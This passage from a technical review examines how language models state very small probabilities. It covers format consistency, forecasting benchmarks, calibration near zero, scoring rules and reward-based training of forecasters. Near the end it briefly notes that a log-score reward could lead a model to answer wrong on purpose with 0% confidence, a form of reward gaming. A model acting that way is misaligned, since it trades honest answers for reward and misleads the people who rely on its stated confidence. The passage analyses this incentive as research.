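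The guaranteed profit from two inconsistent answers stays small when both are low, because a trader can't earn much by betting against an event that already has a low price. When the higher answer is 1%, the profit can't exceed about 0.01, even if the other answer is one in a trillion. The two medians for AI-caused extinction in the human survey, 2% and 1 in 30 million, give about the same guaranteed profit as answers of 50% and 64%.

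Andrews and Sarkar's version, which limits the total amount the trader can bet, is even less suited to rare events. The guaranteed profit from two answers to the same question is half the difference between them, so answers of 2% and 1 in 30 million give almost the same profit as answers of 50% and 52%.

Both measures are valid because they describe what inconsistency would cost someone who takes small bets at the stated prices. But when the possible loss is huge, the ratio between the probabilities is what matters, so a test of tiny probabilities should use log odds as its main measure. Arbitrage is still useful for comparing a model's inconsistencies between formats with its other logical errors, since it puts them all on one scale.

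### What a pass would leave open

A model that gave "one in a million" as its answer to every question, correctly converted each time, would have a format difference of zero. Paleka and colleagues similarly note that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of their checks. Such a model could be detected only on the questions with known answers, not on the open ones.

Agreement is also weak evidence when the prompt includes reference events. If a model picks the rarest event on the list in every format, as some people apparently did, its answers will match. The conversations with a shorter list can reveal this, because the answers would rise to the lowest probability on that list in all five formats.

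Making a model more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but its forecasts did not reliably improve. Across models, the correlation between accuracy and consistency on questions with the same meaning was 0.57 for prediction-market questions but only 0.13 for questions drawn from news articles.

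If the formats agreed even on the open questions, the notation would no longer be a reason to doubt the model's estimates, but the estimates in every format could still be wrong by the same factor.

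## How accurate models are on rare events

Researchers have to compare a model's estimates with actual outcomes or a known frequency to find out whether they are accurate. On ordinary questions about the near future, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. It is much harder to tell whether these systems can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 event from a 1 in 100,000 one.

### Why the evidence is thin

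Suppose a model gives each of 3,000 unrelated events a probability of 1 in 1,000, and such events do happen that often. On average, three will happen. The chance that none happens is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%.

For this model, the number of events will be between one and six 92% of the time, so a researcher would probably accept any result in that range. But a model with inaccurate forecasts can easily get the same result:

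| How often the events really happen | Expected number out of 3,000 | Chance that none happens | Chance that one to six happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 26% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.5 | 22% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% | 92% |
| 1 in 500 | 6 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Suppose a model gives each of 3,000 independent events a probability of 1 in 1,000, so about three should happen. An error by a factor of two will usually go unnoticed. A tenfold underestimate is easy to spot, because about 30 events happen instead of three. A tenfold overestimate is harder to spot. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, at least one event will still happen in 26% of such tests. The other 74% will have none, but so will 5% of tests of a calibrated model.

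For forecasts of one in a million, the same test would take three million questions. ForecastBench, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), tests models on 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and software generates the rest from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. Some are clearly about unlikely events, such as whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would lose a world record within a month. If 25 questions in each round were about 1 in 1,000 events (an invented figure), collecting 3,000 of them would take more than four and a half years, and developers would have replaced the model several times by then.

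The questions also have to be unrelated, and many aren't. The benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet* had 72,136 yes/no markets from only 1,367 events, an average of 53 per event. "Who will win the NBA championship?" produces a separate market for each team, and one surprise winner affects all of them. These markets therefore provide much less evidence than 72,136 unrelated questions would.

### Level with the best human forecasters

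According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. Cassi AI's system ranked highest among them, followed closely by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

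The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so the comparison with them depends on a statistical extrapolation. It also has no separate results for small probabilities. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty, which gives less credit for doing well on easy questions. A question about a very unlikely event counts as easy if everyone gives it a probability close to zero.

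Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares professional forecasters with AI bots on the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

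The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 0.26 points is therefore like giving the right answer a probability of 50.13% instead of 50%. Individual professionals still did well, taking the top four places and six of the top ten.

The previous comparison, in spring 2026, used 99 questions, of which 63 were yes/no. Even if all 63 had been about 1-in-1,000 events, there would have been a 94% chance that none of the events happened. A tournament of that size can show that bots have caught up with professionals on typical questions, but it provides little evidence about accuracy on rare events.

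### How models do below 10%

In 2024, the developers of one forecasting system noticed that their models avoided probabilities below 5%, even when the evidence supported lower ones. Such a model can still look calibrated. Suppose it gives 5% to every event in two equally large groups, where the real chance is 0.1% in the first and 9.9% in the second. About 5% of the events will happen, which matches the forecast, even though the forecast was 50 times too high for the first group.

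Newer models seem to give low probabilities more often. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that OpenAI's o3 often gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and that it was almost always right when it did. In one of Jhang's examples, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a probability as low as 0.5%.

Low forecasts aren't necessarily accurate, though. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all about events that were settled in October or November 2025. Each model had to answer yes or no and then state its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". The results for forecasts below 10% look alarming:

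| Model | Times it answered "no" | Times it put "yes" below 50% | Forecasts below 10% | Average of these forecasts | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 38 | 4.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 73 | 3.9% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 10 | 4.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 1 | 3.0% | 0% |

Most of these numbers are probably unreliable. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but put the probability of "yes" below 50% only once. It most likely gave its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes", so a confident "no" would count as a near-certain "yes". Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek show the same mismatch to a lesser degree.

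Claude's results are easier to interpret because its two counts nearly match. Its forecasts implied that about two of the 36 events it rated unlikely would happen, and seven did. If the forecasts were accurate and the events unrelated, the chance of seven or more happening would be less than 1%. Claude's low forecasts therefore appear to have been too low, the opposite of the problem from 2024. The size of the error is uncertain because, with only 36 forecasts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%.

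Outdated information may also explain the result. The models saw only each question and its description, and Claude's knowledge ended in April 2025. Some events that looked unlikely in April may have become likely by October, and a system that searched the news could have detected the change.

The models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* received both news and current market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied market prices when it had them. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. Copying is a sensible way to forecast because prediction markets are usually accurate. But o3's success below 10% may be partly due to the prices, and someone who asks about a risk that nobody trades on won't have a price to give the model.

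Both benchmarks also put all forecasts from 0 to 10% into one group, so their calibration results can't show how many were below 5% or 1%. They measure errors in percentage points, which hides large relative errors near zero.

Developers' adjustments make the models' own tendencies even harder to see. In a survey of prize winners from Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, 38% said they limited how high or low their bots' forecasts could go. This protects a bot from confident mistakes but also prevents it from reporting tiny probabilities. Other developers instead push forecasts towards 0 or 1, which Alur and colleagues found made the forecasts more accurate.

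### Growth that suddenly stops

Stronger models usually forecast better, but Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an exception. They asked up to 30 models to forecast five percentiles for each of several quantities, such as the number of new cases in an epidemic. The outcome should stay below the 90th percentile, for example, 90% of the time.

The tail in this study consists of unusually high values, not events with tiny probabilities. The two are connected, because the forecast probability that an epidemic reaches a million cases depends on how far the forecast extends into high values.

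The main test, ForecastBench-Sim (FBSim), uses a strategy game in which AI players build empires. A model reads a report on the game and forecasts, for instance, how much money or territory an empire will have later. The simulated worlds are new, so the models can't have learned the outcomes in training. Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by general capability and by accuracy. More capable models tended to be more accurate on the nearest forecasts (the correlation between the two rankings was +0.67) and less accurate on the most distant ones (−0.42).

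To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models saw 60 days of growth and forecast up to 210 days ahead. For comparison, another set of simulations had steady, linear growth before a similar drop. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real data:

| What the models forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
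|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics with exponential growth | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth followed by a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months after December 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases from 1928 to 1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 (could be chance) |

The problem arises when accelerating growth reverses. A sudden drop alone doesn't cause it, since stronger models did better when growth had been linear. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew a reversal had occurred. The measles data are more convincing in this respect, because they include every season with usable records, whether or not the outbreak was severe.

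Stronger models recognise exponential growth and extend it further into the future, which raises their 90th percentile a great deal but hardly moves their 10th. When the growth stops, the 90th percentile is far too high, and the penalty increases with the size of the error. The penalty for a 90th percentile is 10% of its distance from the outcome if the outcome is lower, and 90% if the outcome is higher. Suppose an epidemic ends up with 1,000 daily cases. A model whose 90th percentile was 2,000 gets a penalty of 100, and one whose 90th percentile was 200,000 gets 19,900.

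Recognizing that a trend could end doesn't always make a model's forecast more accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. When asked directly, models correctly identified a hyperinflation crisis in 46 of 48 tests. Telling them which country they were forecasting didn't improve the pattern for hyperinflation, though it reversed the pattern for COVID-19.

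The problem also persisted across elicitation formats. In one experiment, versions of Llama 3.1 made the same kind of error when they continued a series of numbers instead of stating percentiles. The larger version did worse than the smaller one, and versions trained to follow instructions did worse than those without this training. None of the experiments compared percentages with odds or "1 in X".

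The paper's title makes stronger models sound worse than they are. For the average model, only 61% of the game outcomes and 21% of the measles outcomes were below the model's predicted 90th percentile, when 90% should have been. Stronger models came closer to 90%, but their average score was worse because their overshoots could be enormous.

Stronger models also did better on yes/no questions, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and accuracy in the game. For measles, the researchers used the models' percentiles to calculate the chance that cases would exceed various thresholds, and stronger models did better at every threshold. A health official should therefore probably use a stronger model to predict whether an outbreak will exceed a hospital's capacity, but the same model might give a number that is far too high when asked how bad the outbreak could get.

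Ten percent of outcomes exceeded even the highest measles threshold, so these results don't cover anything as rare as 1 in 1,000. The models are no longer the newest, and most did little or no reasoning in the experiments with real data. But more reasoning may not solve the problem. Among the 11 models that reasoned by default in the game, the correlation for the most distant forecasts was −0.56, although with so few models this could be chance.

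### Checking estimates against known frequencies

For some rare events, researchers can check a model's estimate against population statistics instead of waiting for thousands of forecasts to resolve. Lightning strikes about 270 of the 330 million people in the United States each year, or about 1 in 1.2 million. Chance alone would change that total by only about 6% from year to year, so these counts give a far more precise probability than any forecasting benchmark could. They immediately show that a model's estimate of 1 in 12,000 is about 100 times too high.

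Few researchers seem to have tested models in this way on probabilities below 1 in 1,000. Jackson and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it measured how chatbots interpret the word "rare". The chatbots might do much better if asked how often a particular drug causes a particular side effect.

Accurate answers about famous risks would be weak evidence that a model can estimate rare events, because it may have memorized the published figures. A harder test would use frequencies that are in official records but rarely quoted, such as the chance that a woman in her forties in Ohio dies from a fall this year. The model would have to work out an estimate, as it does for risks that have no published figure.

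An easier test is whether a model gives improbable events a higher probability than impossible ones. In a 2025 study, language models didn't do this reliably. But the study used token probabilities from older and smaller models. Such scores don't measure how likely an event is, as Wagner and Abend argue. Impossible events are also common in fiction. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would write if asked directly how likely an improbable event is.

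### What good average accuracy can tell us

Good results on ordinary questions are some evidence that a model is accurate on rare events. To forecast ordinary questions well, a model has to find relevant facts, know how often similar things have happened and notice when circumstances have changed, and these skills also help with rare events. Good results also make it unlikely that the model often gives very low probabilities to things that then happen, because a few such mistakes would greatly worsen its average score.

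Average scores protect much less against overestimates of rare events than against underestimates, because overestimates barely change the score. On a Metaculus question about something that doesn't happen, a team that said 1% scores only about one point less than a team that said 0.001%, although its probability was 1,000 times higher.

Matching superforecasters doesn't show that a model is accurate on very rare events, because their forecasts of those events are just as hard to check. A model that matched them on every question would also share any errors they make with probabilities near zero.

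On questions like those in ForecastBench, a 20% forecast from one of the best systems is about as trustworthy as a superforecaster's. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 from the same system may also be right, but the system's benchmark results would be almost the same if the true probability were 1 in 1,000.

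## Scoring forecasts near zero

The scores researchers use hide many errors about rare events. Most benchmarks rely on the Brier score or the log score, which both reward honest forecasts but treat small probabilities very differently. Developers also use these scores as rewards in training, so weaknesses in the scores may affect the numbers models learn to write.

In the formulas below, p is the true probability of an event and q is the probability a forecaster states. Lower scores are better.

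### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. One example is to score a forecast q by its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes the event has probability p, the expected score is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p). If p is below one half, this gets smaller as q falls, so the best answer is zero, whether the person believes the chance is 40% or 1 in 10,000. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, has a related defect, because 49% and 0.0001% earn the same credit. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*,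 advise against using accuracy as the main measure for yes/no questions.

The Brier score squares the distance. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when q = p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

The log score is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so its expected value is −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of the expected score in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected score is therefore lowest at q = p, so this rule is strictly proper too.

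Both results are about averages, and for rare events it takes a lot of data to get close to the average. If 10,000 independent events each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, there is a 37% chance that none happens. If none happens, a forecaster who said "1 in a million" every time would score better than one who gave the true probability. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by recommending a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' scores, so that a comparison can be inconclusive.

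### Two forecasts, both wrong by a factor of 100

Suppose an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance. One forecaster says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in a million. Each forecaster's excess loss is the expected score minus the expected score for stating the truth. It is (q − p)² for the Brier score and p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) for the log score:

| | Says 1 in 100 | Says 1 in a million | Ratio |
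|---|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier loss | 0.000098 | 0.0000000098 | 10,000 to 1 |
| Excess log loss (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms) | 0.0095 | 0.00036 | 26 to 1 |

Both rules penalise the overestimate more, although the two forecasts are wrong by the same factor. The Brier score depends on the distance from the true probability in percentage points, which is 0.99 for the overestimate and 0.0099 for the underestimate.

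Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero can beat a reasonable estimate. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance. A forecast of 0 gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400, even though a forecast of 0 rules out something that does happen. Serafini and colleagues state the general rule that when the true probability is below one half, zero beats every forecast more than twice that probability. In the running example, zero beats anything above 1 in 5,000.

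Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. That conclusion is too strong in general. A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the true probability gets the best expected score, and how two wrong forecasts should be ranked depends on what people will use them for.

Excess Brier loss is proportional to the average cost of wrong decisions in one simple setting. Suppose people can pay a fee to avoid a $1 loss, and all fees from $0 to $1 are equally common. Paying makes sense if the probability of the loss is higher than the fee in dollars, so a wrong forecast leads to a wrong decision only when the fee lies between q and p. Averaged over all fees, these wrong decisions cost (q − p)²/2, half the excess Brier loss. The forecast of 1 in 100 causes mistakes for about 1% of possible fees, and the forecast of 1 in a million for about 0.01%. The Brier score is therefore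 a sensible measure unless many decisions depend on tiny probabilities.

Averaging Brier scores over a mixed set of questions makes skill on rare events even harder to detect. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others averages about 0.125. One who forecasts 5% for every rare event, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions, gets a better average, about 0.1. If the rare events had a 1 in 10,000 chance, perfect foresight would improve the average score on those questions by only 0.0001.

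Calibration alone doesn't show how useful a forecast is, so forecasts also need a proper score. Paleka and colleagues use the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but the forecast is much more useful. It also has better (lower) proper scores, with an average Brier score of 0.0085 instead of 0.0099 and an average log score of 0.032 instead of 0.056.

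### A loss based on ratios

The Itakura-Saito loss depends only on the ratio between the true and stated probabilities:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The Itakura-Saito loss is zero when the true probability p and the stated probability q match. For the forecaster who says 1 in 100, p/q is 0.01 and the loss is about 3.6. For the one who says 1 in a million, p/q is 100 and the loss is about 94. The underestimate's loss is now 26 times as large, the reverse of their order under log loss. The factor of 26 also appeared in the table because, near zero, the excess log loss is almost exactly p times the Itakura-Saito loss with the true and stated probabilities swapped.

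This loss also corresponds to a kind of decision. Suppose a precaution always costs $1,000, and the loss it prevents can be any size, with each order of magnitude equally common. The forecaster who says 1 in 100 would pay $1,000 to prevent a loss of just over $100,000. The true expected loss is about $10, so this wastes roughly $990, and no overestimate can waste more than $1,000 on one decision. The forecaster who says 1 in a million would refuse to pay $1,000 to prevent a loss of just under $1 billion, although the true expected loss is almost $100,000. For extinction and other enormous disasters, this seems to describe the problem better than fees spread evenly between $0 and $1.

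The Itakura-Saito loss requires a known or estimated true probability, because treating an event that didn't happen as p = 0 makes the loss infinite for every forecast. A version for single outcomes scores a forecast q as ln(q) if the event doesn't happen and 1/q + ln(q) if it does. But a single event that happens after a forecast of one in a million adds about a million to the total, so the average would be too noisy to be useful in any realistic test.

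Wu and Hilton (2024) could use the loss in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* because they had computed the true probabilities. They fed random text to three small language models and measured how often each model's top choice for the next token was a particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each of eight types of text, then picked 256 tokens with frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tested four methods of estimating these frequencies with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of the tokens to be the top choice even once.

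Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura-Saito loss because it is proper and works across many orders of magnitude. With squared error, the most common tokens would have dominated the results. The two methods that searched for inputs likely to produce a given token did best. One of the other two methods fitted a bell curve to the model's internal scores and did barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate.

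In this experiment, researchers estimate how often a model produces an output, whereas a stated probability describes an event in the world. The scoring problem is the same, because the loss only compares an estimate with a true probability. Wu and Hilton used billions of runs to find the true probability. For lightning or lotteries, it can come from official counts or arithmetic, but there is no comparable source for human extinction.

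### Choosing which error costs more

Wu and Hilton's methods often gave an estimate of exactly zero, for which the Itakura-Saito loss is infinite. They therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this adjustment improves the estimates before scoring by using the true probabilities, which nobody would have outside a benchmark.

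In July 2026, they proposed a family of losses that avoids the repair, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. With p as the truth and q as the estimate, it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q

The integral adds up a penalty for every probability t between the truth p and the estimate. The factor (t − p) makes the penalty grow with distance from the truth, and the second factor weights each part of the scale. A larger α puts more weight near zero, which increases the penalty for underestimates. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

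The family includes several familiar rules. If ε is zero, α = 0 gives half the excess Brier loss, and α = 2 gives the Itakura-Saito loss. Near zero, α = 1 nearly matches the excess log loss. When Parulekar and Liu average over many events, they also multiply each loss by p^(α − 2), so that a tenfold error costs about the same whether the event is rare or extremely rare. With this weight, the running example gives:

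| α | Similar to | Says 1 in 100 | Says 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier score | 4,900 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Log score | 94 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito loss | 3.6 | 94 |
| 3 | | 0.49 | 4,900 |

At α = 1.5, the score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally when they are off by the same factor. Parulekar and Liu suggest this value for neutral comparisons and values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, where many false alarms may be acceptable. An α of 3 penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, and the imbalance is as large as the Brier score's, which runs the other way.

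The choice of α can change which method scores better. Parulekar and Liu compared their estimation method with one by Wu and Hilton, which tended to overestimate. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. At α = 2, Wu and Hilton's did better because overestimating kept it from incurring the largest penalties. Some of the true probabilities were also uncertain. An output with a frequency of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48%.

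The constant ε makes forecasts of zero comparable with other estimates, but it also determines how large their penalty is. Parulekar and Liu's rule of thumb would set ε to 1 in 100 million for the running example. At α = 2, the penalty is then about 9,990 for a forecast of zero, compared with 93 for a forecast of 1 in a million. If ε is ten times larger, the penalty for zero falls to about 993.

The weight p^(α − 2) can favor a misstated probability when the forecaster is unsure of the true one. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The event's probability is then the average of the two, 0.505%. This answer minimizes the expected Itakura-Saito loss, because the weight is always 1 when α = 2. At α = 1.5, the weight is larger when the true probability is smaller, and the best answer falls to 0.1%. The best answer is also 0.1% under another common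 measure, the squared difference between log probabilities. Parulekar and Liu argue that forecasters have no reason to misstate a probability under their weights, but this holds only for forecasters who know the true value.

### Infinite penalties and clipping

The log score is infinite if a forecaster says 0% and the event happens. One such mistake makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Researchers usually prevent this by clipping, which means raising every forecast below some limit to that limit. The worst possible penalty is then 6.9 with a limit of 0.1%, or 20.7 with a limit of one in a billion.

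The limit also determines the smallest probability worth stating. If it is 0.1%, forecasts of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and zero are all scored as 0.1%. In the running example, a forecaster who says 1 in a million gets the same excess loss, 0.00067, as one who gives the correct 1 in 10,000, and more data won't separate them. Clipping at 0.1% may be harmless in a contest about elections, but it makes the score useless for comparing estimates of extinction risk.

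Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet* that a log score with a minimum probability is not exactly proper. The effect depends on how the software applies the minimum. If it clips the forecast, an honest forecast still has the best expected score, though many dishonest ones can tie with it. But suppose it raises only the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and only if that probability was below 0.1%. A forecast of zero then gets a perfect score if the event doesn't happen and the same penalty as a forecast of 0.1% if it does. Zero therefore has the best expected score whenever the true probability is below about 0.27%.

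Errors in the recorded outcomes create another lower limit. If 1% of outcomes are wrong, events with a 1 in 10,000 chance will be recorded as happening about 1.01% of the time. Under any proper score, a forecaster who says 1 in 100 then does better than one who states the true probability. Paleka and colleagues analyse a simple case in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 1% of outcomes wrong, a forecaster gets the best log score by never going below 2% or above 98%. With 5% wrong, the limits are about 9% and 91%. They cite error rates of 1% to 5% for questions resolved by an AI search tool, so such errors could easily affect real tests.

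### Training a model on its score

Scoring rules can also serve as rewards. The model states a probability, software scores it once the outcome is known, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, with the negative Brier score as the reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) used the same reward on live questions and found that forecasts improved over eight days of training.

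Such rewards give a model hardly any reason to distinguish between tiny probabilities:

| Mistake | Excess Brier loss | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Saying 60% when the truth is 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| Saying 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.00099 |
| Saying 1 in a million when the truth is 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for confusing one in a million with one in a thousand is one ten-thousandth of the penalty for saying 60% when the true probability is 50%. A model trained on this score could become an excellent forecaster of elections and still give almost any small number for a rare disaster. The log score is much better in this respect. Its penalty for saying one in a thousand when the truth is one in a million is about a twentieth of its penalty for the 60% forecast, and its penalty for the reverse error is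 about a third.

Clipping forecasts can remove that advantage. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B with the log score on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, and limited its forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Under those limits, the log score doesn't penalize either of the thousandfold errors in the table. On 293 ordinary questions from Metaculus, training improved the average Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and narrowed the average gap between forecasts and outcomes from 0.22 to 0.10. The original model was a weak starting point, with a worse log score than always forecasting 50% would give. Like the forecasting benchmarks, this test has no separate results for very small probabilities.

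Allowing more precise forecasts would not have helped much with so few questions. If a tenth of the training questions had been about 1 in 1,000 events (an invented share), such an event would have happened about once in every two training runs. When one does happen, a correct forecast of 1 in 1,000 gets a terrible score, so the reward pushes the model away from the right answer to that question. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to invent reasons for what happened instead of weighing the evidence available beforehand.

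The training method can distort small probabilities even when the score is proper. GRPO, a common method, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues show that this division can change the probability that training encourages, because rewards may vary more for one outcome than for another.

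For a yes/no question with a Brier reward, their formula implies that if the model's answers are close together, training moves it approximately towards the true odds multiplied by the odds it currently states. A model that correctly says 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so the new target is 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. A small constant in the formula weakens the effect for very small probabilities. Ye and colleagues left out the division when they trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and make forecasts. The questions often had several possible answers, and the model's Brier score, summed over the answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. When they put the division back, the forecasts got worse, although the model picked the right answer about as often.

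Too much training can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this may happen after many passes through the same questions, and suggests stopping early. A model that gives more forecasts of 0.01% after training may therefore not have become better at recognising rare events.

Developers of general assistants have a reason to prefer the Brier score despite its weakness near zero, because training with the log score can reward deliberately wrong answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence. Each answer earned one point if correct and zero if wrong, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. Under this rule, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points by stating 50% confidence.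 With the log score, it would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it could do better by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence, which earns exactly zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a score with a limited penalty avoids this problem if correct answers earn enough.

The method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of questions from 0.37, for a model rewarded only for being right, to 0.03, with almost no change in accuracy. The problem with the log score doesn't arise in forecasting, because a forecaster can't choose an easier event to predict.

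Each of these rewards also trains only one notation. *FutureWorld* gives the worst possible reward, −1, to any answer that isn't a valid probability between 0 and 1. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the paper on the 14-billion-parameter forecaster, describes the same rule, along with a milder one that treats an unreadable answer as a forecast of 50%. That forecaster therefore gets practice in writing decimals, but not in giving the same estimate as "1 in X" or as odds.

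No published study seems to have tested whether training on scores helps a model tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in a million risk. Events with known frequencies would be a good place to start, because the reward could compare the stated probability with the true one, with no need to wait for a rare outcome. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes a similar choice for a different task. Its developers knew the correct answers, so they scored all the model's probabilities directly. Rewarding the model for one randomly chosen answer at a time would have pushed it in the same direction as the Brier score on average, but with more noise.

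## Ways of asking that may improve small estimates

Changing a question is much easier than retraining a model. Psychologists and risk analysts have developed many ways of asking about small probabilities, mostly for use with people. Almost nobody has measured how these methods affect a model's estimates below 1%, but simple arithmetic can show how several of them would fail.

### Showing known risks first

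Reference events give a forecaster something to compare an unfamiliar risk with. Hearing how rarely lightning kills people brought Rodriguez's estimate for deaths from bee and wasp stings close to the real figure of about 1 in 50,000. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger then suggested a second comparison, bicycle accidents, which kill more people than stings do. With lightning as a lower limit and bicycles as an upper one, a forecaster has much less room for error than with one comparison.

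Karger expects such lists to help because most people rarely deal with events as rare as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and so have little sense of what these numbers mean. This reason is weaker for language models, since including the figure for lightning in the prompt adds little if the model can already recall it. The figure may still anchor the model's answer.

The list of probabilities can also determine the answer, as it did for the people who picked the lowest one listed even after researchers had shortened the list. Researchers can repeat the question with a shorter list, and they can also extend the list well below any plausible answer.

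### Comparing events without asking for a number

A forecaster can also compare the event with one known risk at a time and say only which is more likely. Suppose there are nine reference events, each ten times rarer than the one before, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 billion. A forecaster who starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time needs at most four comparisons to find which two neighbours the new event falls between. If these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and every comparison was right, an estimate of 1 in 32,000 is off by a factor of 3.2 at most.

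Answers to comparison questions contain no digits, so dropped zeros and a preference for round numbers can't affect them directly. But a model may internally estimate the probability of extinction at "about 1%" and correctly rank that above the probability of death by lightning. Its four comparisons would then reproduce the estimate it would have given in percent.

Engineers have used a related method for systems with many parts that can fail. In *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019), an expert estimates the probability of one "cornerstone" event directly. The expert then compares every other event with it on a verbal scale, from "equally likely" to "absolutely" more or less likely, and a formula converts these ratings into probabilities. Any error in the cornerstone estimate carries over to the other events. The verbal ratings also suit tiny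 risks poorly, because "absolutely less likely" could mean ten times or a million times less likely, and the formula must use a single ratio.

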